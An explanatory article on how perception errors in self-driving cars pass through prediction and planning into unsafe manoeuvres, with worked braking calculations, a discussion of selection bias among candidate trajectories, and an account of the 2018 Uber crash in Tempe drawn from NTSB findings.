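# How perception errors become unsafe plans in self-driving cars

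## From sensor data to a driving decision

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. It collects readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), uses them to build a description of the car's surroundings, and chooses a path that is safe according to that description. This description, called the *world representation*, includes the positions, speeds and classes of surrounding objects, as well as lanes, signals and free space. If it is wrong and the error goes undetected, the car can carry out a dangerous manoeuvre that would have been sensible had the description been correct.

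The classical design is a chain of modules, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives their usual order. Perception turns sensor data into objects, drivable areas, positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and a control layer turns these into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

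One ordinary scene can illustrate every step from sensor data to a driving decision. A car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a street with a van parked on the right. About 28 metres ahead, a cyclist is passing the van on the traffic side at 4 metres per second. The example uses real data formats with illustrative numbers.

### The cyclist, module by module

The robotaxi company Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that lidar provides 3D geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. The cyclist appears in the data as a small cluster of lidar points next to the van's much larger one, a patch of image that partly overlaps the van, and a radar return that includes a speed.

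Detection turns this raw data into boxes. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, part of the documentation for Baidu's open-source driving software, describes a lidar pipeline that first uses a map to filter out points outside the road surface and junctions. A neural network then groups the remaining points into objects, and another step fits a box around each. The map therefore limits what can count as an obstacle before any detector runs. The cyclist is on the road and passes the filter, but it is harder to tell whether the two neighbouring clusters of points are one object or two.

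In *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a lidar detector on an existing network. The detector first separates foreground points from background and proposes rough boxes, then refines them. Each final box is defined by the usual seven numbers (three for location, three for size and one for orientation) and comes with a class and a score.

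Classification puts a label on the box. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software that robot programs use to exchange data. Its *ObjectClassification* message format has twelve labels, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, unknown, and a label for things a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf. Each label has a probability between 0 and 1. Some road users don't fit these labels well. For example, a person pushing a bicycle has no label of their own.

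Tracking links boxes from successive moments that belong to the same object, and gives each object an identity and a velocity. Calculating the cyclist's speed from position takes at least two lidar sweeps. If the tracker links the wrong boxes, such as the cyclist's in one sweep and that of the van's rear corner in the next, the calculated speed will be wrong even if both boxes are accurate.

The prediction module takes the tracked objects and the map, and adds possible future paths to each object. In Autoware, another open-source driving system, the *map based prediction* module applies its map-based method only to objects above a set minimum speed, so a speed error from the tracker can also change the kind of forecast an object gets. Suppose the prediction module returns two paths for the cyclist. In one (probability 0.7), the cyclist rides straight past the van. In the other (0.3), the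 cyclist swings out towards the car's lane to keep clear of an opening door.

The planner receives all of this, along with the car's own position and speed, the map, the destination and the state of any traffic lights. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides the planner's work into path planning, behaviour planning and motion planning. Here the path runs straight down the street, the behaviour might be "pass the cyclist slowly", and motion planning sets the exact curve and speeds.

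Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner* shows how plain that last calculation can be. To pass an object near the car's path, it sets a speed by linear interpolation on the sideways gap $l$:

$$v = v_{min} + (v_{max} - v_{min})\,\frac{l - l_{min}}{l_{max} - l_{min}}$$

Suppose the planner limits the car's speed near bicycles to 3 m/s at a gap of 0.5 metres and 9 m/s at a gap of 1.5 metres. With the cyclist one metre from the car's side, the planner slows the car to 6 m/s, halfway between the two limits. The limits can differ by object class, so the planned speed can depend on the object's label as well as its distance.

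The planner outputs a trajectory, which the control layer follows. Autoware's *Planning* documentation describes the trajectory as a list of up to 100 points, each with a time, a position, speeds, an acceleration and wheel angles. The list contains no information about the cyclist, so even a controller that tracks trajectories perfectly will follow a bad one.

### The object record

The same documentation lists the fields the planner receives for each object, and Autoware's current interface description still has the main parts. The table below shows what the record might look like for the cyclist. The right-hand column shows what the Obstacle Cruise Planner copies into its own data structure.

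| Field | Value for the cyclist | In the planner's own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | object 4172 | Yes |
| Existence probability | 0.91 | No |
| Class, with scores | bicycle 0.74, pedestrian 0.19, unknown 0.07 | One class entry |
| Position | 28.0 m ahead, 2.2 m to the right | Yes |
| Position covariance | variance 0.16 m² lengthwise, 0.09 m² sideways | No |
| Velocity | 4.0 m/s, straight ahead | Yes |
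| Velocity covariance | variance 0.25 m²/s² lengthwise | No |
| Acceleration, with covariance | 0.1 m/s², variance 0.04 m²/s⁴ | No |
| Size | 1.8 m long, 0.6 m wide, 1.7 m high | Yes |
| Predicted paths | straight on 0.7, swing out 0.3 | Yes |

A covariance is a matrix that describes how far an estimate may be off. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and the other entries describe how the errors vary together. For a velocity estimate of 4 m/s, a variance of 0.25 means a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the errors follow a bell curve and the variance is accurate, the true velocity lies between 3 and 5 m/s about 95 per cent of the time.

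None of that reaches the planner's working copy, which instead has two yes-or-no flags, one for whether the heading is reliable and one for the velocity. Perception may already have removed objects with a low existence probability, but the planner treats the remaining objects the same whether their probability was 0.91 or 0.55. It does receive a confidence for each predicted path. But when it decides whether to adjust its speed for a moving object outside its own path, it checks only the object's most likely path for a collision, so that check leaves out the 0.3 chance that the cyclist swings out.

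This is one planner in one open-source system. Robotaxi companies generally do not publish their message formats, so theirs may differ, but the pattern seems to be common. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, says that modular interfaces often pass on only selected quantities, such as position, velocity and distance. Li and colleagues complain that most detection networks give no explicit measure of confidence, and that the planning software acts on their output anyway.

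The missing information is often available earlier in the pipeline. ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object*, the record for a commercial automotive radar, has an existence probability, a percentage for each class, and standard deviations for position and velocity. In *New perception architecture*, a forum thread about Autoware's message design, a developer pointed out that sending only abstracted objects means relying on the sensor software to filter the raw data correctly and on the covariance and classification quality to convey uncertainty. A planner that drops those two fields loses all the uncertainty information that this design provides.

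Modular systems can pass uncertainty on to the planner. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that gives the planner the probabilities of each intention, the forecast covariances and the error in the car's own position. But the planner may not use this information well. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) found that even planners designed to reason about prediction and planning together generally failed to integrate the predictions effectively, no matter how accurate the predictions were.

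### Names for what goes wrong

A *false negative* is a real object that has no record. If the detector merges the cyclist's points with the van's, the planner receives one slightly oversized van and no entry for the cyclist, not even one with a low score. According to Autoware's documentation, the cruise planner uses only the object list and not the lidar points, so it cannot deal with an obstacle that recognition has lost. A newer module, described in the September 2026 version of ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*, keeps the nearest obstacle it was stopping for on its list for a set time after the detection disappears. This helps when a detection flickers, but not when the detector never found the cyclist.

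A *false positive* is the reverse, a record of an object that isn't there. The van's side window reflects the rider, and perception reports a second cyclist in the middle of the lane. The car brakes hard to avoid this nonexistent cyclist, risking a rear-end collision with the car following closely.

Records can also describe a real object wrongly. Suppose the tracker reports the cyclist's speed as 0.4 m/s. If no fault, warning or low-confidence flag accompanies the error, it is a *silent error*, like the merged cyclist above. Autoware's planner receives a system status from a diagnostic module, with values from "normal" to a failed emergency manoeuvre. But a status based on component health would stay at "normal" during both errors, because the sensors work and the software runs on time.

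In an *interface failure*, each module handles its input as designed, and the harm comes from what passes or fails to pass between them. For example, the prediction module may fairly estimate a 0.3 probability that a cyclist will swing out. The planner, following its specification, checks only the more likely path, which has a probability of 0.7, and the cyclist then swings out. Both modules would pass if tested separately.

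Much of this follows from the difference between a *point estimate* and a *belief*. A point estimate is a single best value passed on without its uncertainty, such as "the cyclist is doing 4.0 m/s". A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the scene. It might put the speed around 4 m/s with a spread of 0.5 m/s, and treat the object as probably a bicycle but perhaps a pedestrian, and probably going straight on. The full record in the table is fairly close to a belief about one object, while the planner's copy is mostly point estimates.

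Li and colleagues split a neural network's uncertainty into two kinds by source. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise and gaps in the data, as when the van's mirror hides part of the rider and only a few lidar points land on the rest. Training the network on more examples would not reveal the hidden part.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, such as when the rider is on a cargo bike with a large box in front and the training data included no bikes like it. Training on more relevant examples reduces this uncertainty.

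*Calibration* is how closely a detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a thousand objects that a well-calibrated detector labels "bicycle" with probability 0.9, about 900 should be bicycles. Calibration is a property of many outputs, so nobody can tell from the cyclist's 0.74 alone whether the detector is well calibrated.

### Two things called a "world model"

Some engineers say "world model" for the world representation, the car's current account of what is around it. In recent machine-learning papers the phrase usually means a *learned world model*, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will develop, often given the car's own actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, uses it this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives a common formula:

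$$p_{\theta}(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\leq t},\, a_{\leq t},\, c)$$

Here $o$ stands for observations such as camera frames, $a$ for the car's actions, $c$ for any optional controls, and $\theta$ for the network's learned weights. The expression is the probability of the next observation given everything observed and done so far. If the network receives the last few seconds of video and the action "brake", it might generate frames in which the cyclist pulls ahead. If the action is "keep going" instead, it might generate frames in which the gap closes.

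*3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) divides such networks into generative models, which synthesise plausible scenes, and predictive models, which forecast how an observed scene will continue. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, is a generative model that produces simulated camera and lidar data for testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses "world model" for the company's main driving network, which lists current objects, predicts behaviour and proposes trajectories. There the term covers both a world representation and a learned world model. The representation can be wrong about the present, for example by omitting a cyclist, while the learned model can include the cyclist and still forecast the next three seconds incorrectly.

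### One network instead of a chain

The main alternative to the modular design is *end-to-end* driving, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering commands. No programmer has to decide what an object record contains. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains the appeal: a hand-written record will keep some information of little use and discard some that may be crucial, whereas a network can learn in training what to keep. The table above has no field for the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, but a learned description could preserve it.

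"End-to-end" can also describe only the training. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, says a system can keep separate modules and still send the error signal from the final driving decision back through all of them. Waymo says it does this. Its modules exchange *embeddings*, learned lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, but the system also produces explicit objects and road elements, which help with safety checks. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines the designs differently, with an end-to-end system doing the core driving and a classical safety system running in parallel.

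So deployed systems mix the two designs, at least where companies have described them in any detail. Tesla and the British company Wayve nevertheless promote their systems as one network, and Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai warned of competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems in an interview with Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Understanding AI suggests that marketing may be part of the reason companies present their systems as one network, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which the company has published very little.

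## How a small error produces a dangerous plan

Whether a car runs a chain of modules or one network, its software has to settle on one trajectory out of many. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, describe this choice as expected utility maximisation, and say that many modern planners still follow some variant of it. The same problem can be written with costs in place of utilities:

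$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[\,C(s,a)\,]$$

Here $A$ is the set of trajectories the car could follow, $s$ is a possible state of the scene, $b$ is the belief, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of following trajectory $a$ in state $s$. The cost covers collisions, discomfort, broken traffic rules and lost time. The planner averages each trajectory's cost over the possible states, weighting each state by its probability under $b$, and picks the trajectory with the lowest average.

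This formula does not include the true state. If the true state is $s_0$, the actual cost is $C(s_0, a^{*})$, and the minimisation does not keep that cost low when $b$ gives $s_0$ little or no probability. A planner that receives only a point estimate solves the same problem with all the probability on one state.

Li and Yang give an example with a traffic cone. A car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a 6-metre road. The cone is really between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, so the car would clear it, but perception places it between 0 and 1 metre left of centre. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to hitting the cone and a penalty of 5 to braking hard, wherever the cone is. Given the true position, driving on has no penalty, so it is the better choice. Given the perceived position, driving on has a penalty of 10, so the car brakes hard for a cone that isn't in its way. If the cone were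 really in the car's path and perception placed it 2 to 3 metres left of centre, the same planner would drive into it.

Other errors don't change the planner's choice. In the appendix to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, the car has a one-in-three chance of clearing the cone. Driving on then carries an average penalty of 6.7, so braking is the right choice. If the perception system wrongly places the cone directly in the car's path, the planner still brakes, because the error only increases braking's advantage. An error that changes how the planner ranks its options is a *planning-critical error*, and researchers have developed formal measures of such errors.

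### A pedestrian with the wrong speed

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A pedestrian is 45 metres ahead and 4.5 metres outside the car's corridor, the strip of road it is about to drive through. She is walking towards the corridor at 1.5 m/s, so she and the car will reach the same point after 3 seconds. The perception system locates her correctly and identifies her as a pedestrian, but reports her speed as zero.

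With the correct speed this is an easy problem. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 18.75 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. It therefore has to start braking within the first 26.25 metres, which take 1.75 seconds. At that moment the pedestrian is still about 1.9 metres outside the corridor. Plenty of people stand that far from passing cars, and her position alone gives the planner no reason to brake. Her speed is what distinguishes her from someone waiting for a bus.

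Because her reported speed is zero, the forecast is that she will stay 4.5 metres outside the corridor. Driving straight on therefore carries no collision penalty, while braking does carry a penalty, so the planner holds 15 m/s. That is the best choice for the scene in the world representation, but in the real scene the car hits her.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues bypassed the perception software of Apollo 3.5 in a simulator and gave its planner an object list containing errors they controlled. They ran each experiment at least 30 times. In one scenario, a jaywalker crossed the car's path. The list included the jaywalker in every frame, but with some probability the tracker lost the link to the previous frame and treated the person as a new object, with no past positions from which to calculate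 a speed. As that probability approached one half, Apollo could not predict the jaywalker's path and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

Adding random noise to the jaywalker's position in the same scenario made no major difference to safety, although the error sounds far worse than a missing speed. The noise was up to 12 per cent of the distance and 1.5 degrees of direction. At 45 metres, that would be a standard deviation of 5.4 metres along the line of sight and 1.2 metres across it. However, the result comes from an old version of Apollo that also failed with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, even when its object list was perfect, so the planner is probably partly to blame.

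Perception errors of ordinary size can produce a dangerous plan. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann et al., 2024) built a model that imitates a real detector's mistakes, then searched it for the errors that would most disrupt a planner trained on driving data. The successful errors were about the size of the detector's usual errors or smaller, yet some made the planner accelerate for no reason or collide. Because the search looked for worst cases, it doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in normal driving.

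*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several perception pipelines in the CARLA driving simulator on 155 routes that require braking, with three versions of the traffic on each. The pipelines missed some of the required braking, but only 2 to 8 of each pipeline's 465 drives ended in a preventable collision. Most perception errors therefore don't cause a collision, even on routes chosen for their hazards.

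Counting missed objects would not find every harmful error either. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that 71 to 85 per cent of end-to-end planners' collisions were with objects the planner had detected. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner placed a box with a score of at least 0.2 within 2 metres of it, even if the estimated speed was wrong. A vehicle with the same error as the pedestrian above would therefore count as detected. The figure may include collisions caused by wrong speeds as well as by bad planning, and it doesn't separate the two.

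### When braking is worth it

Simplify the planner's choice to two options, braking and carrying on. Let $p$ be the probability of a collision if the car carries on, and assume for now that braking certainly prevents it. Carrying on has an expected cost of $p \, C_{crash}$, and braking costs $C_{brake}$ whatever the pedestrian does. The planner should brake when

$$p > \frac{C_{brake}}{C_{crash}}$$

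In the cone example the ratio is 5 to 10, so the planner brakes once a collision is more likely than not. Hitting a person is far worse relative to a hard stop. If the ratio is 1 to 1,000, the planner brakes once the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1 per cent. The table compares three inputs the planner might receive about the pedestrian, whom the car is actually certain to hit if it carries on.

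| Input to the planner | Collision probability | Expected cost of carrying on | Cost of braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief with substantial doubt | 10% | 100 | 1 | Brake |
| Point estimate, speed zero | 0% | 0 | 1 | Carry on |
| Confident error | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | Carry on |

The 10 per cent belief is badly wrong, since the true figure is close to 100, but it still leads to the right action, as would a belief of 1 per cent. The confident error also gives the planner a probability, but it is too low, so the car hits the pedestrian just as it does with the point estimate. Sending probabilities to the planner helps only if the probability of the true state stays above the threshold.

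Small differences in the reported uncertainty can decide whether the car brakes. Suppose perception reports the pedestrian's speed as zero with a bell-curve error, and that she is on a collision course if she is really walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s or more. The collision probability is 10 per cent if the standard deviation is 1.17 m/s, but 0.01 per cent if it is 0.40 m/s. The planner switches from carrying on to braking when the standard deviation reaches about 0.49 m/s. The cyclist's record in the previous section had a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, which would be just enough to make the car brake here, provided the planner read that field.

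Lowering the threshold until the car brakes for anything doubtful would make it brake unnecessarily. With a threshold of zero, it would stop for anyone standing on a pavement. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar system that reported a nonexistent object about 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Avoiding it would never have taken more than gentle braking, at most 1.6 m/s², but over the whole event the unnecessary braking added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed, for a car travelling at about 8 m/s.

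The rule also changes once it is too late to stop. Braking then turns a fast crash into a slower one, and the condition becomes

$$p\,(C_{crash} - C_{slower}) > C_{brake}$$

Impact speed is the most direct factor in how badly a pedestrian is hurt, according to research cited in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making and Path Planning* (2022).

### Why the best-looking plan is often overrated

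The pedestrian example needs only two options, but real planners compare many. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, describes a planner that generates and ranks 60 candidate trajectories. Picking the best of many imperfect scores introduces its own bias, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines in business decisions.

Suppose a planner scores 20 equally good trajectories, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The trajectory with the highest score very likely has a large positive error. The largest of 20 such errors averages about $1.9\,\sigma$, so the highest score is too high by about that much on average. If the planner minimizes cost instead, the trajectory with the lowest estimated cost is probably the one whose cost it has underestimated most.

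The bias grows slowly with the number of options. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, put it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.54 for ten and 1.74 for fifteen. It shrinks when some options are clearly better than others. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that with three options whose true values are evenly spaced, the winner is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of a simulation error, so the bias shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

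Selection bias can be large outside simulations too. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö analysed 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects, with up to 33 alternatives each. They estimated that only about 24 per cent of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns came from systematically optimistic estimates, and that most of the rest came from choosing the alternative that looked best.

This applies to driving only if the scoring errors differ from one trajectory to the next. They may differ when a neural network scores each trajectory separately, or when the planner estimates each trajectory's cost from its own random sample of possible scenes. They may also differ when the trajectories depend on different parts of the world representation. For example, if one trajectory passes a van on the left and another waits behind it, a missed motorcyclist in the left lane affects only the first trajectory's score.

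Trajectories share many errors, however. Twenty slightly different paths straight down the street all depend on the same record of a pedestrian. If the errors of any two trajectories have correlation $\rho$, the bias for 20 equally good options falls to about $1.9\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.9, that is $0.6\,\sigma$. An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

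The error in the pedestrian's speed falls between these cases. It removes the collision cost from every trajectory in which the car carries on, so choosing among those adds little further bias. But the cost of the braking trajectories stays about the same, so they now rank below all the trajectories that carry on. A shared error leaves the ranking unchanged only if it affects all the options equally, including the safe ones.

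The planner's choice of path also favours missed hazards over invented ones. It tends to avoid paths that look worse because of an invented hazard and take paths that look better because of a missed one. Even if perception makes both errors equally often, missed hazards should therefore be more common on the trajectories that cars actually drive than across the full set of candidates. A planner that searches inside a learned world model can exploit the model's errors in the same way.

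There is little direct evidence of the optimizer's curse in driving. *FlowR2A* reports scenes in which most of the 60 candidates were feasible and the planner still picked one of the few that failed. The optimizer's curse would produce such failures, but the paper attributes them to the quality of the ranking model, and a poor ranking model could cause them without selection bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö review earlier work showing that Bayesian modelling can remove the bias by pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulling noisier estimates more strongly. To do this, a planner would need a measure of how noisy each score is, which a score calculated from point estimates does not include.

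### How safe options expire

So far the choice has been between braking now and never braking. A real planner remakes its decision many times a second, so it can carry on for one more cycle and wait for better data. *PORCA* (2018) describes a planner for driving among pedestrians that does this explicitly. It keeps a set of probabilities for where each pedestrian intends to go. It then searches through the ways the scene could develop, carries out only the first action of its plan and searches again.

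Waiting is reasonable if the next few frames will probably settle the question and the car can still stop afterwards. With a silent error, the next frame contains the same wrong speed, so waiting doesn't help, and the car covers another 1.5 metres every tenth of a second. The table shows what happens in the pedestrian example. The last column gives the impact speed if the car starts braking at that moment, at 6 m/s².

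| Time | Distance left | Pedestrian's distance from the corridor | Braking needed to stop in time | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 m | 4.5 m | 2.5 m/s² | None |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 3.0 m | 3.75 m/s² | None |
| 1.75 s | 18.75 m | 1.9 m | 6 m/s² | None |
| 2.0 s | 15 m | 1.5 m | 7.5 m/s² | 24 km/h |
| 2.25 s | 11.25 m | 1.1 m | 10 m/s² | 34 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.75 m | 15 m/s² | 42 km/h |

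Kaul and colleagues class deceleration above 6 m/s² as emergency braking and treat 10 m/s² as the most a car can achieve. They also allow 0.3 seconds between sensing and braking. With that delay, the planner in this example has to decide by 1.45 seconds, when the pedestrian is still 2.3 metres outside the corridor.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the *Time to Brake* as the latest moment at which braking can still prevent the collision, and the *Time to Steer* as the equivalent for steering. Suppose the next lane is empty and the car would miss the pedestrian by shifting 1 metre sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the shift takes 0.63 seconds, so steering can prevent the collision until about 2.4 seconds. If the next lane is occupied, the car can't steer away, so its last chance to avoid the collision comes earlier. *Evaluation of automated driving system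 safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) defines a collision as unavoidable once no evasive manoeuvre would prevent it.

A planner could calculate all these deadlines, but it would use the pedestrian's position and motion from its world representation. There, she is standing still outside the corridor, so the planner would predict no collision and calculate no deadline.

If the planner runs ten times a second, it produces 18 plans before the braking deadline. Each one uses the same zero speed and is almost the same as the one before, moved forward a little. All 18 depend on one error, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. They would still look like a steady, well-supported decision to an engineer reading the log, and a second program that checks plans for sudden changes would not flag them.

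Some of this stability is deliberate. The planner in *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020) considers the previous trajectory alongside new candidates as the starting point for the next plan, and will very probably choose it again if conditions have changed little. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) goes further and multiplies the cost of the previous choice by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.8, for example, the robot switches to a plan that passes the obstacles on different sides only if its cost is more than 20 per cent lower. This is reasonable because frequent switching between such plans can itself cause a collision. If a car is about to hit someone, a 20 per cent reduction makes no difference once the collision cost is included. At a setting of 0, however, the planner keeps to the same side whatever the cost.

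The more serious delay is usually in getting correct information to the planner. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run in which Apollo hit a pedestrian half a second after first detecting them. The response can also be late without a perception error. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested an end-to-end driving model whose internal data clearly distinguished a hazard from an empty road. With the hazard 8 metres away, most of the model's planned trajectories slowed almost to a stop but still entered the space the hazard occupied.

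A brief perception error can delay braking even after the error has ended. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), researchers made the vehicle in front vanish from perception for a short time on a highway. Gaps longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions came after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. When Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle, they similarly found that the length of detection gaps affected the collision rate much more than their frequency. The car could cope with frequent failures if each was short enough.

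How much a gap in detection matters depends on what the car could have done during it. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the scene in front of a car travelling at 14 m/s, with braking limited to 4 m/s² for comfort and a stopping distance of about 30 metres. Missing the obstacle was worst at 30 metres, where detecting it would have just prevented a crash. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit it anyway. Kaul and colleagues found a much longer but less serious miss, in which a detector failed to report a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. Both vehicles were slowing to a stop, and the braking needed to avoid a collision never rose above 2.4 m/s².

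## Recorded failures

Perception and planning errors have also caused crashes and traffic violations on public roads. Two US agencies hold most of the detailed records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. A company that recalls its vehicles or software files a "Part 573" report with NHTSA that describes the defect and the remedy. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update the company sends to its own cars.

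These documents vary a lot in detail. After a fatal crash in 2018, NTSB investigators could trace what the car's software did in the last six seconds before the crash, in places in tenths of a second. Companies write the Part 573 reports themselves and may explain a defect in a paragraph or two. The form has a separate field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in its reports on school buses, construction zones and flooding.

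The recorded cases fall roughly into four groups: the software lost the history of something it had sensed, misinterpreted an event, drew a wrong conclusion about another road user, or prioritized the wrong hazard.

### Lost history: Tempe, March 2018

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the software recorded.

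Radar detected the woman in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane. The software tracked her until impact but kept changing its label for her.

| Time before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
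| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

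The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The wrong labels did most of their damage when they changed, because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to forecast its path whenever the object's class changed. After each change, it had only one position and no speed estimate.

The new forecast depended on the object's class. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as static, and it counted a static object as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path. So for four seconds the software predicted that the woman would either stand still or move along the next lane, and never that she would walk across the road.

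Even a correct label might not have been enough. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it could forecast their path from their observed speed only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The car had everything it needed for a correct forecast in a series of detections moving steadily towards its lane, but the software discarded that series each time the object's label changed. Uber had designed it to do this, so the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. This was both a silent error and an interface failure.

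The planner continued as if the lane would stay clear. The car began to slow slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected a static object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it reclassified the object as a bicycle in the middle of the lane, and the planned maneuver would no longer work.

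Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency it began what Uber called *action suppression*. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the hazard was still there after that second, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

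Under these limits, if deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ to a maximum of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. It would have had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane. By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², even if the brakes had responded instantly.

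The system then suppressed braking for the next second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph). Without the suppression, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to around 50 km/h, because the brakes would still have been building up force for most of that time. The delay made the crash worse, but the system had already lost most of the available time to wrong forecasts.

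Uber revised its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed action suppression, let the car brake to soften a crash it couldn't prevent, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no suppression, the same calculation gives an impact speed of around 35 km/h. Uber also left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on during automated driving. It had previously been off because the two systems' radars used the same frequency and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

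Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, forecast that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was Uber's own simulation. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the preserved history contributed. The result does suggest that the sensors had recorded enough information to prevent the crash.

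Uber also told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about roads like the one in Tempe.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross at that spot, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

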